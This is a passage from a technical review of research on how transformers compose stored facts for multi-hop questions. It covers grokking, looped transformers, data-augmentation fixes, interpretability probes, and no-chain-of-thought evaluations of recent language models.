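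The researchers do not know how the target at the second *'s* changes the second hop. It may create a competing route. To predict Michelle's relations, the main vector at that position has to represent her too, and the answer position can read both that vector and the slot. For bridges in the first graph, training could gradually make the second hop depend on the main vector. That route would fail for entities that had never been bridges, even with the right name in the slot. Hiding the main vector from the answer position late in training would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

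The efficiency argument for grokking does not predict the decline, because a model that uses one copy of each fact for both hops still has less to store. Tianyi Zhang and Chen turned off weight decay from epoch 2,000 in four runs with p_ref targets, which raised final OOD accuracy in three runs but lowered it by 28 points in the fourth. Two other optimiser changes, keeping the learning rate constant and damping small updates, also failed to remove the decline.

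### From one sentence pattern to ordinary text

The mini-language has a single sentence pattern, and the looped models have only about 3.4 million weights. Baton-Q₀ benefits from the fixed pattern because the answer always follows *is*, so its helper can start from that token. In ordinary text, "Barack married Michelle" and "Michelle, Barack's wife" state the same fact without *is*. Training also repeats the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. Language models usually see a given text far fewer times, so they might never reach the stage where accuracy falls.

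The plain looped model's failure under the next-token loss is weaker evidence than Baton-Q₀'s decline, because the plain model also failed under the answer-only loss. It may have needed more two-hop sentences, since the more successful plain looped models of Zili Zhang and colleagues had 7.2 per ID fact. But when Tianyi Zhang and Chen doubled Baton-Q₀'s two-hop sentences from two to four per fact, its final OOD accuracy under the next-token loss fell from 52 to 29 per cent, averaged over the same four runs.

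Two studies show that the choice of training targets also matters in other looped models, but neither tests whether models trained with the next-token loss can compose OOD facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) found that single facts become readable much earlier when training sets a target after every loop. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) found that later loops greatly improve two-hop answers in Ouro, a family of looped language models trained on every token, but the facts in its tests were given in the prompt.

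A more direct test would train two plain looped models for several million steps, one on every token and one on only the answers, using data with at least 7.2 two-hop sentences per ID fact. If only the answer-only model learned to compose OOD facts, training on every token would be the likely reason the other failed.

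## Can changes to the training data alone repair composition?

Looped transformers let the second lookup use facts that an ordinary network stores only in its lower layers. If the storage explanation is right, giving an ordinary transformer's upper layers their own copies of those facts could also let it answer OOD questions. Using each OOD fact as the second hop of some training question could create the copies, but the fact would then no longer be OOD. Several groups have looked for ways to change the training data without using those facts as second hops, and Venuto and Venuto have come closest to fully repairing composition.

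### Facts in the position of a second hop

Venuto and Venuto keep the ordinary eight-layer network and the usual training data, but add a second statement of every atomic fact, both ID and OOD, that begins with a meaningless placeholder token. The network has to predict only the object of the fact, not the placeholder.

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
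| Single fact | Michelle | *born in* | – | 1964 |
| Two-hop question | Barack | *wife* | *born in* | 1964 |
| Single fact with placeholder | placeholder | Michelle | *born in* | 1964 |

In a two-hop question, the network retrieves the name Michelle at position 2, then combines that name with the relation at position 3. The placeholder moves her name to position 2 and the relation to position 3. OOD facts still never appear in two-hop training questions.

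The main experiments use a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, in which every entity has a fact for every relation. That makes 4,000 atomic facts, of which 200 are OOD. At φ = 12.6, training includes 47,880 two-hop questions, about two thirds of all those that can be built from ID facts.

On this graph, the model's accuracy on questions with two OOD facts rose late, as in other grokking experiments, and reached 100 per cent. Without the placeholder facts, it stayed near zero. The graph is so small that there are only about 200 such questions, but that is enough to establish a difference this large.

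Venuto and Venuto then ran three tests in which they removed parts of the new training data to see which were needed. They repeated two of the tests on the full-size graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations.

| Training data | OOD result, small graph | OOD result, full-size graph |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder format for all facts | Full accuracy | Rising, but incomplete when training ended |
| Placeholder format for OOD facts only | Failure | Failure |
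| Placeholder format for all ID facts and some OOD facts | Partial success | Failure |
| Placeholder format for all facts, no two-hop questions | Failure, on ID questions too | Not tested |

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the full-size graph is harder because it is less dense, with only 20 of the 200 relations applying to each entity. But training time alone may explain the difference. The full-size graph has ten times as many facts, and both models were trained for the same number of steps, so each of its facts came up about a tenth as often. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities, the delay before generalisation stayed at roughly the same number of passes through the data. If the same holds here, the model trained on the full-size graph would need about ten times as many steps. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would eventually succeed, but they lacked the computing resources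 to test this.

### Why should a placeholder help?

Moving a fact one position to the right may not put it in the upper layers. The name "Michelle" is in the input from the start, so the lower layers could look up 1964 just as they do for an ordinary single fact. The upper layers would then not need to store anything, and the model would still fail on OOD questions.

The failed variants suggest that the placeholder helps because it matches the positions used in two-hop questions. From those questions, the upper layers learn to look up ID facts when the bridge entity is at position 2 and the relation at position 3. An ID fact with a placeholder has the same entity and relation at the same positions, so the model can answer it with the lookup it has already learned. If the model comes to handle every fact in this format that way, it has to store the OOD facts in its upper layers too.

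Only the ID facts connect the placeholder format to the second hop. Without them, the lower layers alone can handle the 200 OOD facts. Training also needs two-hop questions, because otherwise the upper layers never learn a second lookup for the placeholder facts to use. Venuto and Venuto offer a similar explanation, in which the ID facts link the new format to the rule of composition.

However, they did not examine the trained model's hidden states, so we can only infer where it stores the OOD facts, though the inference is fairly strong. No training question combines two OOD facts, and the facts are random, so the model can only answer such a question by finding the bridge entity and then looking up the second fact. In an ordinary network, the second lookup happens in later layers, so those layers must hold the second fact.

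Repeating Zili Zhang and colleagues' attention-blocking test on the placeholder facts would be a direct check. Blocking layers 6 to 8 made little difference for ordinary single facts. If it made a large difference for facts with a placeholder, the upper layers would be doing the lookup.

### Is the architecture still to blame?

Venuto and Venuto conclude that the failure on OOD facts is not a fundamental limitation of the architecture. Their small-graph result supports this conclusion if it means that an ordinary transformer has enough layers and storage to compose such facts, and that ordinary training can find a solution.

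Repairing composition through training data alone is consistent with the storage explanation, in which the architecture creates the need for a second copy of each fact and the data determine whether the network makes one. A looped transformer does not need the second copy.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also repairs an ordinary network, by feeding OOD facts directly into the upper layers, but prefers weight sharing because the direct method adds training stages and computation. When the facts were fed in as token embeddings, the network still failed most OO questions. The placeholder facts may work better because they pass through the whole network, so training can adjust how the lower layers process the name "Michelle" at position 2 to make the result match the bridge vector of a two-hop question.

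The placeholder also depends on the layout of the questions. Every two-hop question has three tokens before its answer, so the second hop always occupies the same positions. In ordinary text, a fact about Michelle can appear anywhere in a sentence, and so can a question that depends on it. Venuto and Venuto acknowledge that their format may not carry over directly, and did not test chains longer than two hops.

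### Mapping each bridge entity to itself

A simpler addition is to train the model to answer "Michelle" when the input is "Michelle". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, call this a zero-hop task because it takes no lookup. They found that adding it to training on single facts let GPT-2-type models answer two-hop questions without any two-hop training examples.

Their data are much more restricted than a random graph. Heads, bridges and tails are three separate groups of entities, and the relations of the first hop never occur in the second. In the simplest case, each hop has one relation, such as *wife* for the first and *born in* for the second. Each person in the first group has one wife, and each wife has one birth year. No fact therefore has to serve as a first hop in one question and a second hop in another.

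To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified network that adds up the contributions of its input tokens. Each token has a row of scores, with one score for every possible answer, and

scores(Barack, *wife*, *born in*) = row(Barack) + row(*wife*) + row(*born in*).

The analysis assumes that training finds the matrix W of all these rows that solves

minimise ½ ‖W‖∗², with the right answer at least 1 point ahead of every other answer on every training example.

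Here ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It tends to be small when the rows are built from a few shared patterns. Earlier theory suggests that gradient-based training tends to find solutions with a small nuclear norm, and Lin and colleagues found that the matrices learned in practice looked much like this ideal one.

Part of the proof comes down to simple arithmetic. Training puts three requirements on the scores of Michelle and 1964:

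1. For "Barack, *wife*", Michelle must be at least 1 point ahead. In the best solution she is exactly 1 point ahead.
2. For "Michelle" alone, which is the identity task, Michelle must again be at least 1 point ahead.
3. For "Michelle, *born in*", 1964 must be at least 1 point ahead.

The last two requirements differ only by the token *born in*, so its row must raise the score for 1964 relative to Michelle's by at least 2 points. Adding the same row to "Barack, *wife*" turns Michelle's 1-point lead into a lead of at least 1 point for 1964.

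The right year must also score higher than every other year. The relations raise all years' scores equally, so only Barack's row can separate them. Both Barack's row and Michelle's row have to raise the score of "Michelle", and the simplest solution gives the two rows a shared pattern. Since Michelle's row also raises the score of 1964, Barack's row comes to raise it somewhat too. Lin and colleagues prove that with the identity task, the right answer scores highest on every two-hop question, provided there are enough entities, and that without the task it never does.

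### A shortcut from Barack to 1964

The simplified network has formed a direct association between Barack and 1964, so it answers the question without retrieving Michelle and then looking up her birth year. Because it only adds rows, the order of the words makes no difference. The first relation isn't necessary either, since the same scores give 1964 as the answer to "Barack, *born in*". That would be a mistake if Barack had a birth year of his own, but in these data only the bridge entities have one.

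*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) arrives at the identity task from a theory of analogy. If two entities share one property, a model may give them similar internal vectors and then transfer other properties from one to the other. When a model is trained to answer "Michelle" both for Barack with the relation *wife* and for Michelle with an identity relation, Barack's vector comes to resemble Michelle's. The model then applies whatever it learns about Michelle to Barack too.

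Xu and colleagues prove that their simplified one-block transformer needs the identity examples for two-hop reasoning. They also trained GPT-2 on the same kind of data. With identity examples, it answered 99.7 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the cosine similarity between the two entities was 0.96. Without them, it answered none correctly, and the similarity was 0.02.

But the test question was "Barack, *born in*", with the first relation left out. A model can therefore score well by making an association that would be an error in a larger graph. If a person has 20 facts, the model's representation of him cannot closely resemble those of his wife, his employer and his home town all at once, and to answer two-hop questions about him the model must consider which relation the question names.

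Lin and colleagues' results on harder data show the same limit. They increased the number of first-hop relations, C, from 1 to 9 and kept a single second-hop relation, so each head entity leads to C different answers. A model that had learned which answers belong to Barack, but ignored the first relation, would pick the right one with probability 1/C. The accuracy of both the standard GPT-2 model and the simplified network fell as C increased.

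GPT-2 models that started training with unusually small weights did better than 1/C, so they must have also used the first relation. In these models, and in models with stronger weight decay, the vectors for "Barack, *wife*" and "Michelle" were closer together. This looks more like the shared bridge vector of the composition circuit than a direct shortcut, although Lin and colleagues did not test this by swapping vectors between questions.

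Venuto and Venuto trained a model on single facts and the identity task, with no two-hop questions, using their 200-entity graph. They regard this as an adaptation of the method, not an exact replication. The model fitted its training data but answered no two-hop questions correctly, ID or OOD. Any of the graph's 20 relations can occur in either hop, so each entity starts 400 two-hop questions, whose answers cover roughly 170 of the 200 entities. A direct association between an entity and 170 possible answers is almost useless for picking the right one. The failure is therefore expected if the identity task mainly creates such shortcuts.

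The test left out two-hop questions, so the identity task might still help a model that also trains on them. The storage explanation suggests it would do little for the second hop in an ordinary network, because answering "Michelle" with "Michelle" involves no information about 1964. The task could be more useful in a looped network, where the facts are available but the bridge vector may have the wrong form.

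Even in the simplified setting, Lin and colleagues' additive network answered three-hop questions only when its training data included two-hop questions as well as identity examples. They also added the identity task when fine-tuning pretrained language models on real two-hop facts, but it brought no significant improvement. They suspect that pretraining had already taught the models to repeat a name, and they found that checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, could do so reliably.

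### Adding synthetic facts to raise the ratio

*Grokking in the Wild* uses real facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where φ is only about 0.5. Following the circuit-efficiency argument, it tries to make these facts more like the synthetic ones by raising φ until grokking can occur.

Writing more questions about the same facts can raise φ only up to a limit. In a large random graph with an average of b facts per entity, φ for n-hop questions is at most about bⁿ⁻¹. The limit for two-hop questions is thus about b, and many entities in real collections have only a few facts. So the researchers used the language models GPT-4o and o1-mini to write new atomic facts as well as new questions.

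For composition, they started with 200 atomic facts and 100 questions, and expanded them to 800 facts and 5,000 questions of two or three hops (φ = 6.25). For comparison, they started with only 120 facts and 60 questions, and raised φ to 8. They then trained 8-layer GPT-2-type models for up to about 300,000 steps, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Comparison, ID | Comparison, OOD | Composition, ID | Composition, OOD |
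|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 59 | – | 3 |
| Expanded | 100 | 96 | 93 | 7 |

The paper's headline figure of 95 to 100 per cent therefore applies to comparison but not to OOD composition. Without this training, o1-mini answered 32 per cent of the composition questions correctly, though its own training data may have included the relevant Wikipedia articles.

The paper defines OOD in two ways, so it is unclear whether the test questions use facts that appear in training only as standalone statements. The composition scores support this stricter reading, because ID questions test new combinations of practised facts, and the model got 93 per cent of those right. On the comparison task, the scores of 100 and 96 per cent are too close to tell the two readings apart.

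On the stricter reading, the result agrees with the synthetic experiments, where OOD composition stayed at zero at every φ. A higher average ratio gives the model more practice with facts that already appear in two-hop questions, but the ratio for a withheld fact is still zero.

The paper also claims that false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning by pushing the model to rely on the structure of the data. This is plausible, because the invented facts in the other experiments aren't true either. But the paper reports no scores that compare adding true facts with adding false ones, and it leaves the effect on the model's factual accuracy to future work. A loss of accuracy could be a serious problem in a language model that people rely on for facts, even if its composition improves.

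*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tests more cleanly whether extra data helps with withheld facts. It compares nine ways of expanding the training data and tests separately on people left out of the two-hop training material. A model pretrained with two-hop statements answered 54 per cent of two-hop questions about people who were not held out, but 1 per cent of those about the held-out people. It still answered 75 per cent of single-fact questions about the held-out people. None of the nine methods raised two-hop accuracy for the held-out people above chance.

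### Putting the OOD facts into training questions

He et al. trained a model on two-hop questions about the OOD facts, which the other studies keep out of training. They wanted to find out whether the long training needed for grokking produces anything that more data would not. They used a weight-sharing transformer, the graph of 2,000 entities and φ = 18.

With the usual training data, the model fitted its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became readable on OOD questions, but the model did not yet use it reliably. OOD accuracy levelled off only after a million steps.

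The researchers then added training questions that paired each OOD fact in the test with an ID fact. Each OOD fact appeared in the same hop, first or second, as in the test. No added question contained two OOD facts, so the model never saw the test questions in training. Within 300,000 steps, the model answered OOD questions, and whenever it answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers.

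This speed is to be expected. After the change, the training data uses both facts of a test question in the same positions as the question does, so the question is effectively ID. At φ = 18, even an ordinary transformer answers new ID questions almost as soon as it fits the training data. The experiment shows that enough two-hop examples can replace long training, but not that the model can compose facts that appear only on their own in training.

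He and colleagues find that grokked and non-grokked models follow identical reasoning paths on in-distribution questions. They argue that grokking gradually brings memorised facts into a path that existed early in training, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

Their evidence for an identical path is that the logit lens shows the bridge entity in both models. But the bridge entity was already readable in Ye and colleagues' models while they were still memorising, so this is weak evidence that the rest of the path is in place early in training. The comparison between the two finished models is more convincing because they also behaved alike when He and colleagues taught them new facts.

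### A late rise in accuracy without a readable bridge

In another run, He and colleagues added only the questions that used OOD facts as second hops. OOD accuracy rose long after the model had fitted its training data, so the learning curve looked like grokking. But when they applied the logit lens, they did not find the correct bridge entity in the middle layers, and they call this pattern "fake grokking".

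When this model was later taught new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. The model that had grokked on the usual data could in some cases. The two models had similar accuracy on the original test but had evidently learned different things.

It is less clear that the "fake" model skips the bridge entity. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a model kept improving at composition while its bridge entities became harder to read. The model of He and colleagues might also represent Michelle by a vector that its second hop can use but that the output layer cannot turn into her name. Training on new single facts would then teach it to output "Michelle" without producing that vector, and composition would fail as it did. Moving the vector from one question into another, as Ye and colleagues did, could show whether the model has such a vector.

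The shape of a learning curve is a poor guide to how a model reasons, because accuracy can rise late without a readable bridge, and a model trained on enough two-hop examples can develop the usual circuit without a late rise. The tests on new facts by He and colleagues are more informative, because a model that had learned composition as a general rule should apply it to any fact it learns afterwards.

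### Teaching a trained model new facts

For these tests, He and colleagues gave the trained models 2,000 new atomic facts about existing entities. To prevent forgetting, they also kept 8,000 of the old ID facts and the two-hop questions answerable from those facts. None of the two-hop training questions used a new fact.

Once the grokked model had learned a new fact such as (Barack, *neighbour*, Anna), it could find Anna in the two-hop question "Barack's neighbour was born in" and immediately retrieve her birth year, which it had already learned. But when the new fact was one like (Anna, *employer*, Acme), the model failed on "Barack's neighbour's employer is". It still found Anna but could not use the new fact about her. The model given extra two-hop practice instead of long training showed the same pattern.

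He et al. conclude that even a model with a mature circuit has not fully mastered composition. To use new facts as second hops, their models needed either another long training period or many more examples that included those facts.

Ordinary transformers show the same asymmetry, but here a missing copy of the fact cannot explain it, because both passes use the same weights. More likely, the model has learned to retrieve the employer from the token "Anna", but not yet from the vector its first pass produces for her. The model had trained on the old facts for a million steps, during which these two representations could become more alike, but the effect of that training did not carry over to the new facts.

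The fine-tuning data may have made the task harder than necessary. Only about a fifth of the old ID facts remained, so each could serve as the first hop in only about four of the remaining two-hop questions, compared with 18 in the original training. If frequent training on two-hop questions keeps the bridge vectors close to the tokens' own vectors, four questions per fact may be too few. Repeating the test with all the old facts and questions would show whether new facts still fail as second hops.

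## Do models trained on natural language show the same limits?

Most of the experiments so far used small transformers and facts made of three tokens. Language models learn from ordinary sentences, where the same fact appears in many wordings and often next to related facts. To test whether they have the same trouble with composition, researchers have pretrained models on text they wrote, added invented facts to existing models by fine-tuning, and asked ordinary models about real facts. Questions about real facts come closest to how people use these models, but researchers usually can't check which facts the training text had already combined.

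### Pretraining on invented biographies

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might be "When was this person's friend born?" The training text included five wordings of each biography, with the facts in different orders, because models otherwise have trouble answering questions about single facts.

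Pretraining also included two-hop statements about one group of people, the exposed group. The held-out group appeared only in biographies. Each person's friends and enemies always came from that person's own group, so no held-out person was a bridge in training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on everyone else.

The clearest contrast comes from a model of the Llama 3 design whose two-hop statements took the form of structured records. Its accuracies, in per cent, were these:

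| People in the test | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, not used in fine-tuning | 98 | 77 |
| Held out | 99 | 1 |

The model recalled single facts equally well for both groups, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Increasing model size didn't help when pretraining contained no two-hop statements. GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million weights all correctly answered about 1 per cent of two-hop questions about held-out people.

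The storage explanation predicts this failure, because training never used a held-out person's facts as second hops. But a held-out person's friend is always held out too, so every question about this group is an OO question, and the results don't show which hop failed.

The success on exposed people is also weaker evidence of composition than it looks. The fine-tuning questions left out the people in the test, but pretraining included two-hop statements about the exposed group, some of which may have given the answers directly. Statements that named the bridge entity did not help on their own (accuracy was 2 per cent), but accuracy rose to between 54 and 77 per cent with statements that left it out, as the test questions do. One would expect this if the model was partly recalling answers from its pretraining data. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance even for exposed people.

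Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable rule. If so, the models may have had no second lookup to apply to held-out people, and their failure would be weak evidence about where the facts are stored.

### The cost of each extra hop

Longer chains are hard to learn even when every fact is an ID fact. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on facts and questions in simple English. Their larger dataset has 500 entities in five tiers of 100. Twenty relations link each entity to entities in the next tier, and every question starts from the lowest tier. They trained the model on all the facts and a random sample of questions, then tested it on questions left out of that sample.

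For two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy. For longer chains, the researchers tried fixed multiples of that number until accuracy passed 80 per cent:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that sufficed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

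Accuracy fell abruptly, to 5 per cent for three hops and 6 per cent for four, when the training set had half as many questions as the table gives. However, these runs lasted only 20,000 or 40,000 steps, far fewer than grokking took in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, so smaller training sets might have worked with longer training.

The amount of training data needed seems to depend more on the number of possible relation sequences than on the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The order of training also matters. A model trained first on two-hop questions, with three-hop and then four-hop ones added later, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little.

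Swapping hidden states showed that the four-hop model looks up the entities one after another. Changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later entities mattered further up. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L for chains of k hops,

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per value, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the entity in the question. The limit is very loose. For 16-bit values, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The swapping experiment is much better evidence that depth matters in practice.

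Questions in these data always start from the lowest tier, so no fact is the first hop in one question and the second hop in another. The need for duplicate copies of facts is therefore unlikely to explain the rising requirements, and a language model could fail on long chains even if its upper layers held all the facts it needed.

### Adding invented facts to an existing model

A pretrained language model is trained on far more varied text than any of these small networks, and might have learned a general way to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts about 693 trios, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 trios, training included the single facts and the two-hop question, with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single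 facts, each in 30 wordings.

All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. Without written steps, all four stayed at chance on the 243 new questions. In the two open models, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a city taken from another question, so the models did not give the right answer noticeably more probability.

A small transformer would probably fail this test too, because every test question is an OO question and training has only one two-hop question for every two single facts (φ = 0.5). The 450 training answers are also easy to memorise. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this low ratio may give the model too little incentive to learn composition, so the result doesn't show that the failure is due to where facts are stored.

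They also tried to make the model perform the first hop by adding a loss term that rewarded it for representing the spouse at layer 10 of 32. The model learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve. The experiment therefore did not test whether a readable bridge entity would be enough for the model to answer new two-hop questions.

Llama 3 8B did combine facts without written steps under three conditions:

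- **Both facts in one training document.** Accuracy rose above chance, but the model may have learned a direct association between the person and the city, since one followed the other in the same text.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model found the answer among ten unrelated trios without any fine-tuning, and without having to retrieve either fact from its weights.
- **One fact from pretraining.** The researchers taught the model that, for example, an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 such datasets, accuracy averaged about 20 per cent.

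The last result is the most informative because no document could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it could recall both facts.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, but the storage explanation offers a reason. The new fact serves as the first hop and the real one as the second. During pretraining, the model may have used the fact about Scala's creator as a second hop many times, in sentences that describe the language without naming it. The question would then resemble an OI question, which small transformers eventually learn to answer. The grokked model of He and colleagues could likewise use a newly taught fact immediately as a first hop, but not as a second.

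However, the experiment tests only half of the prediction. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose two facts as long as one comes from pretraining, but they always put the invented fact first. If the storage explanation is right, composing a real first fact with an invented second one should be much harder.

Their own hypothesis is the mismatch already seen in looped models, where a vector that is good for producing the bridge entity's name may not work as an input to the second lookup. This can also explain the success with real second facts, because pretraining may have brought the output and input vectors closer together for a familiar entity such as Scala.

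### Early tests on real facts

An ordinary model tested on real facts may answer correctly because it has read a sentence containing the answer, or may answer wrongly even though part of its computation worked. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues therefore looked for signs of each hop inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

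To test the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition". This raised the hidden state's score for Stevie Wonder in about 70 per cent of cases. To test the second hop, they pushed the hidden state towards a higher score for Stevie Wonder. In about 60 per cent of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those for the direct question about his mother. Both effects occurred in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

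These results are modest because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If the two signs were unrelated, they would still appear together in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of cases, so the average gives no evidence that one hop feeds the other. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. In up to 23 per cent of them, the pathway appeared more than 80 per cent of the time. Signs of the first hop became more common in larger models, but signs of the second did not.

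Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, located the two hops more precisely in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question a model could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. They then copied hidden states into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe whatever entity each state represents.

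In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8 on average, and the answer at layer 17. The bridge usually appeared somewhat later in questions that a model got wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 12 when it didn't. In two of the six models, though, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the questions they got wrong.

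Their best-known experiment, back-patching, lets the model use its lower layers a second time. They selected questions where a model could recall both facts but failed to combine them. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the remaining layers again. The models then answered 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions correctly, depending on the model and the position, with the highest figure coming from Pythia 6.9B.

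This is close to what the storage explanation predicts, because the lower layers could supply a second fact that the upper layers lacked. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. No single pair would recover that many questions, so these figures show what is possible when the best pair is chosen for each question. Back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation, which could help even if the upper layers already held the fact. Kohli and colleagues separated the two effects in small transformers by showing that extra layers with new weights didn't help.

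Chains of more than two hops may work differently. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the last position from about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at about layer 6. A strict sequence of lookups can't produce the answer before the first bridge entity.

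Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that attention later picks out the right one. An early guess from familiar associations would produce the same results, and an entity can be readable in the model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that every correct answer to a long question comes from the composition circuit.

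### Current models without written reasoning

Newer models do much better, but they still combine facts from the prompt more reliably than facts from memory. The most direct comparison is by Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, who built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata and turned off written reasoning in three families of open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. For questions from memory, they used only chains whose individual facts the model knew. For questions from the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 decoy chains. The ranges below show accuracy in per cent across the models:

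| Source of the facts | Two hops | Four hops or more | Six hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 37–64 | At most 12 | 2–6 |
| Prompt only, invented names | 100 | 81 for the best model at four hops | 4–29 |
| Prompt, real names | – | – | 36–71 |

The same models answered every two-hop question when the facts were in the prompt, so they must have some general way of following a chain. The difficulty at two hops comes from using facts stored in the weights. This fits the storage explanation, but it doesn't show whether the second fact is stored in the wrong layers or the bridge entity is represented in the wrong form.

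Models can still struggle when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random graph and asked for any point exactly two links from a starting point, accuracy was only 9 to 40 per cent. That task involves many branching paths, and a point one link away doesn't count.

Models also need a great deal of training before they can compose facts given in the prompt. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu, in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested models with up to 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, on a prompt of seven short sentences. Three sentences each give a person's birth year, three each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33 per cent. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage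 disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. A model of this size can evidently fail to compose facts even when they are in the prompt and it doesn't have to recall them from its weights.

Closed models also struggle with longer chains. In Greenblatt's January 2026 tests, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60 per cent at two hops to 34 per cent at three, and no model did much better than chance at four hops. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

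A related test shows a contrast like the one between comparison and composition. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86 per cent of these right and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent. The models could look up both numbers in parallel. In a harder version, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is ready. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

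Another result fits the storage explanation less well. Adding meaningless text after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent. Each extra token runs through all the layers, but a layer can read only what the layers below it have produced. If the model finds the bridge entity at layer 20, layer 5 can't use it at any position. The extra tokens therefore don't let the second hop use facts stored only in the lower layers. They may give the model more chances to retrieve the bridge early, or to retrieve a weakly stored fact. Either way, some of the failures without the extra tokens must have had a cause other than a missing copy of the second fact in the upper layers.

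### A looped model at the frontier?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a larger jump. In September 2026, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model. One group of questions asks for a chemical element. The model has to find the inventor who gave a capital city's airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions describe the city less and less directly:

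| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three, but calls the test unsystematic. A broader measure also suggests that Astra can do more than earlier models without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates the length of task, measured by how long people need, that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning, and gives 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range. Subramani puts earlier models at two or three minutes, but such tasks include competition mathematics and don't isolate the composition of facts.

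Astra may be a looped transformer. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that it is, while *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (Raschka, 2026) treats the design as a rumour. Subramani suggests that looping helps because the model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, which is the benefit that the storage explanation predicts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Comparing two models that probably also differ in size and training data can't show whether looping caused the improvement, although a large gain from looping would be consistent with the small-scale experiments.

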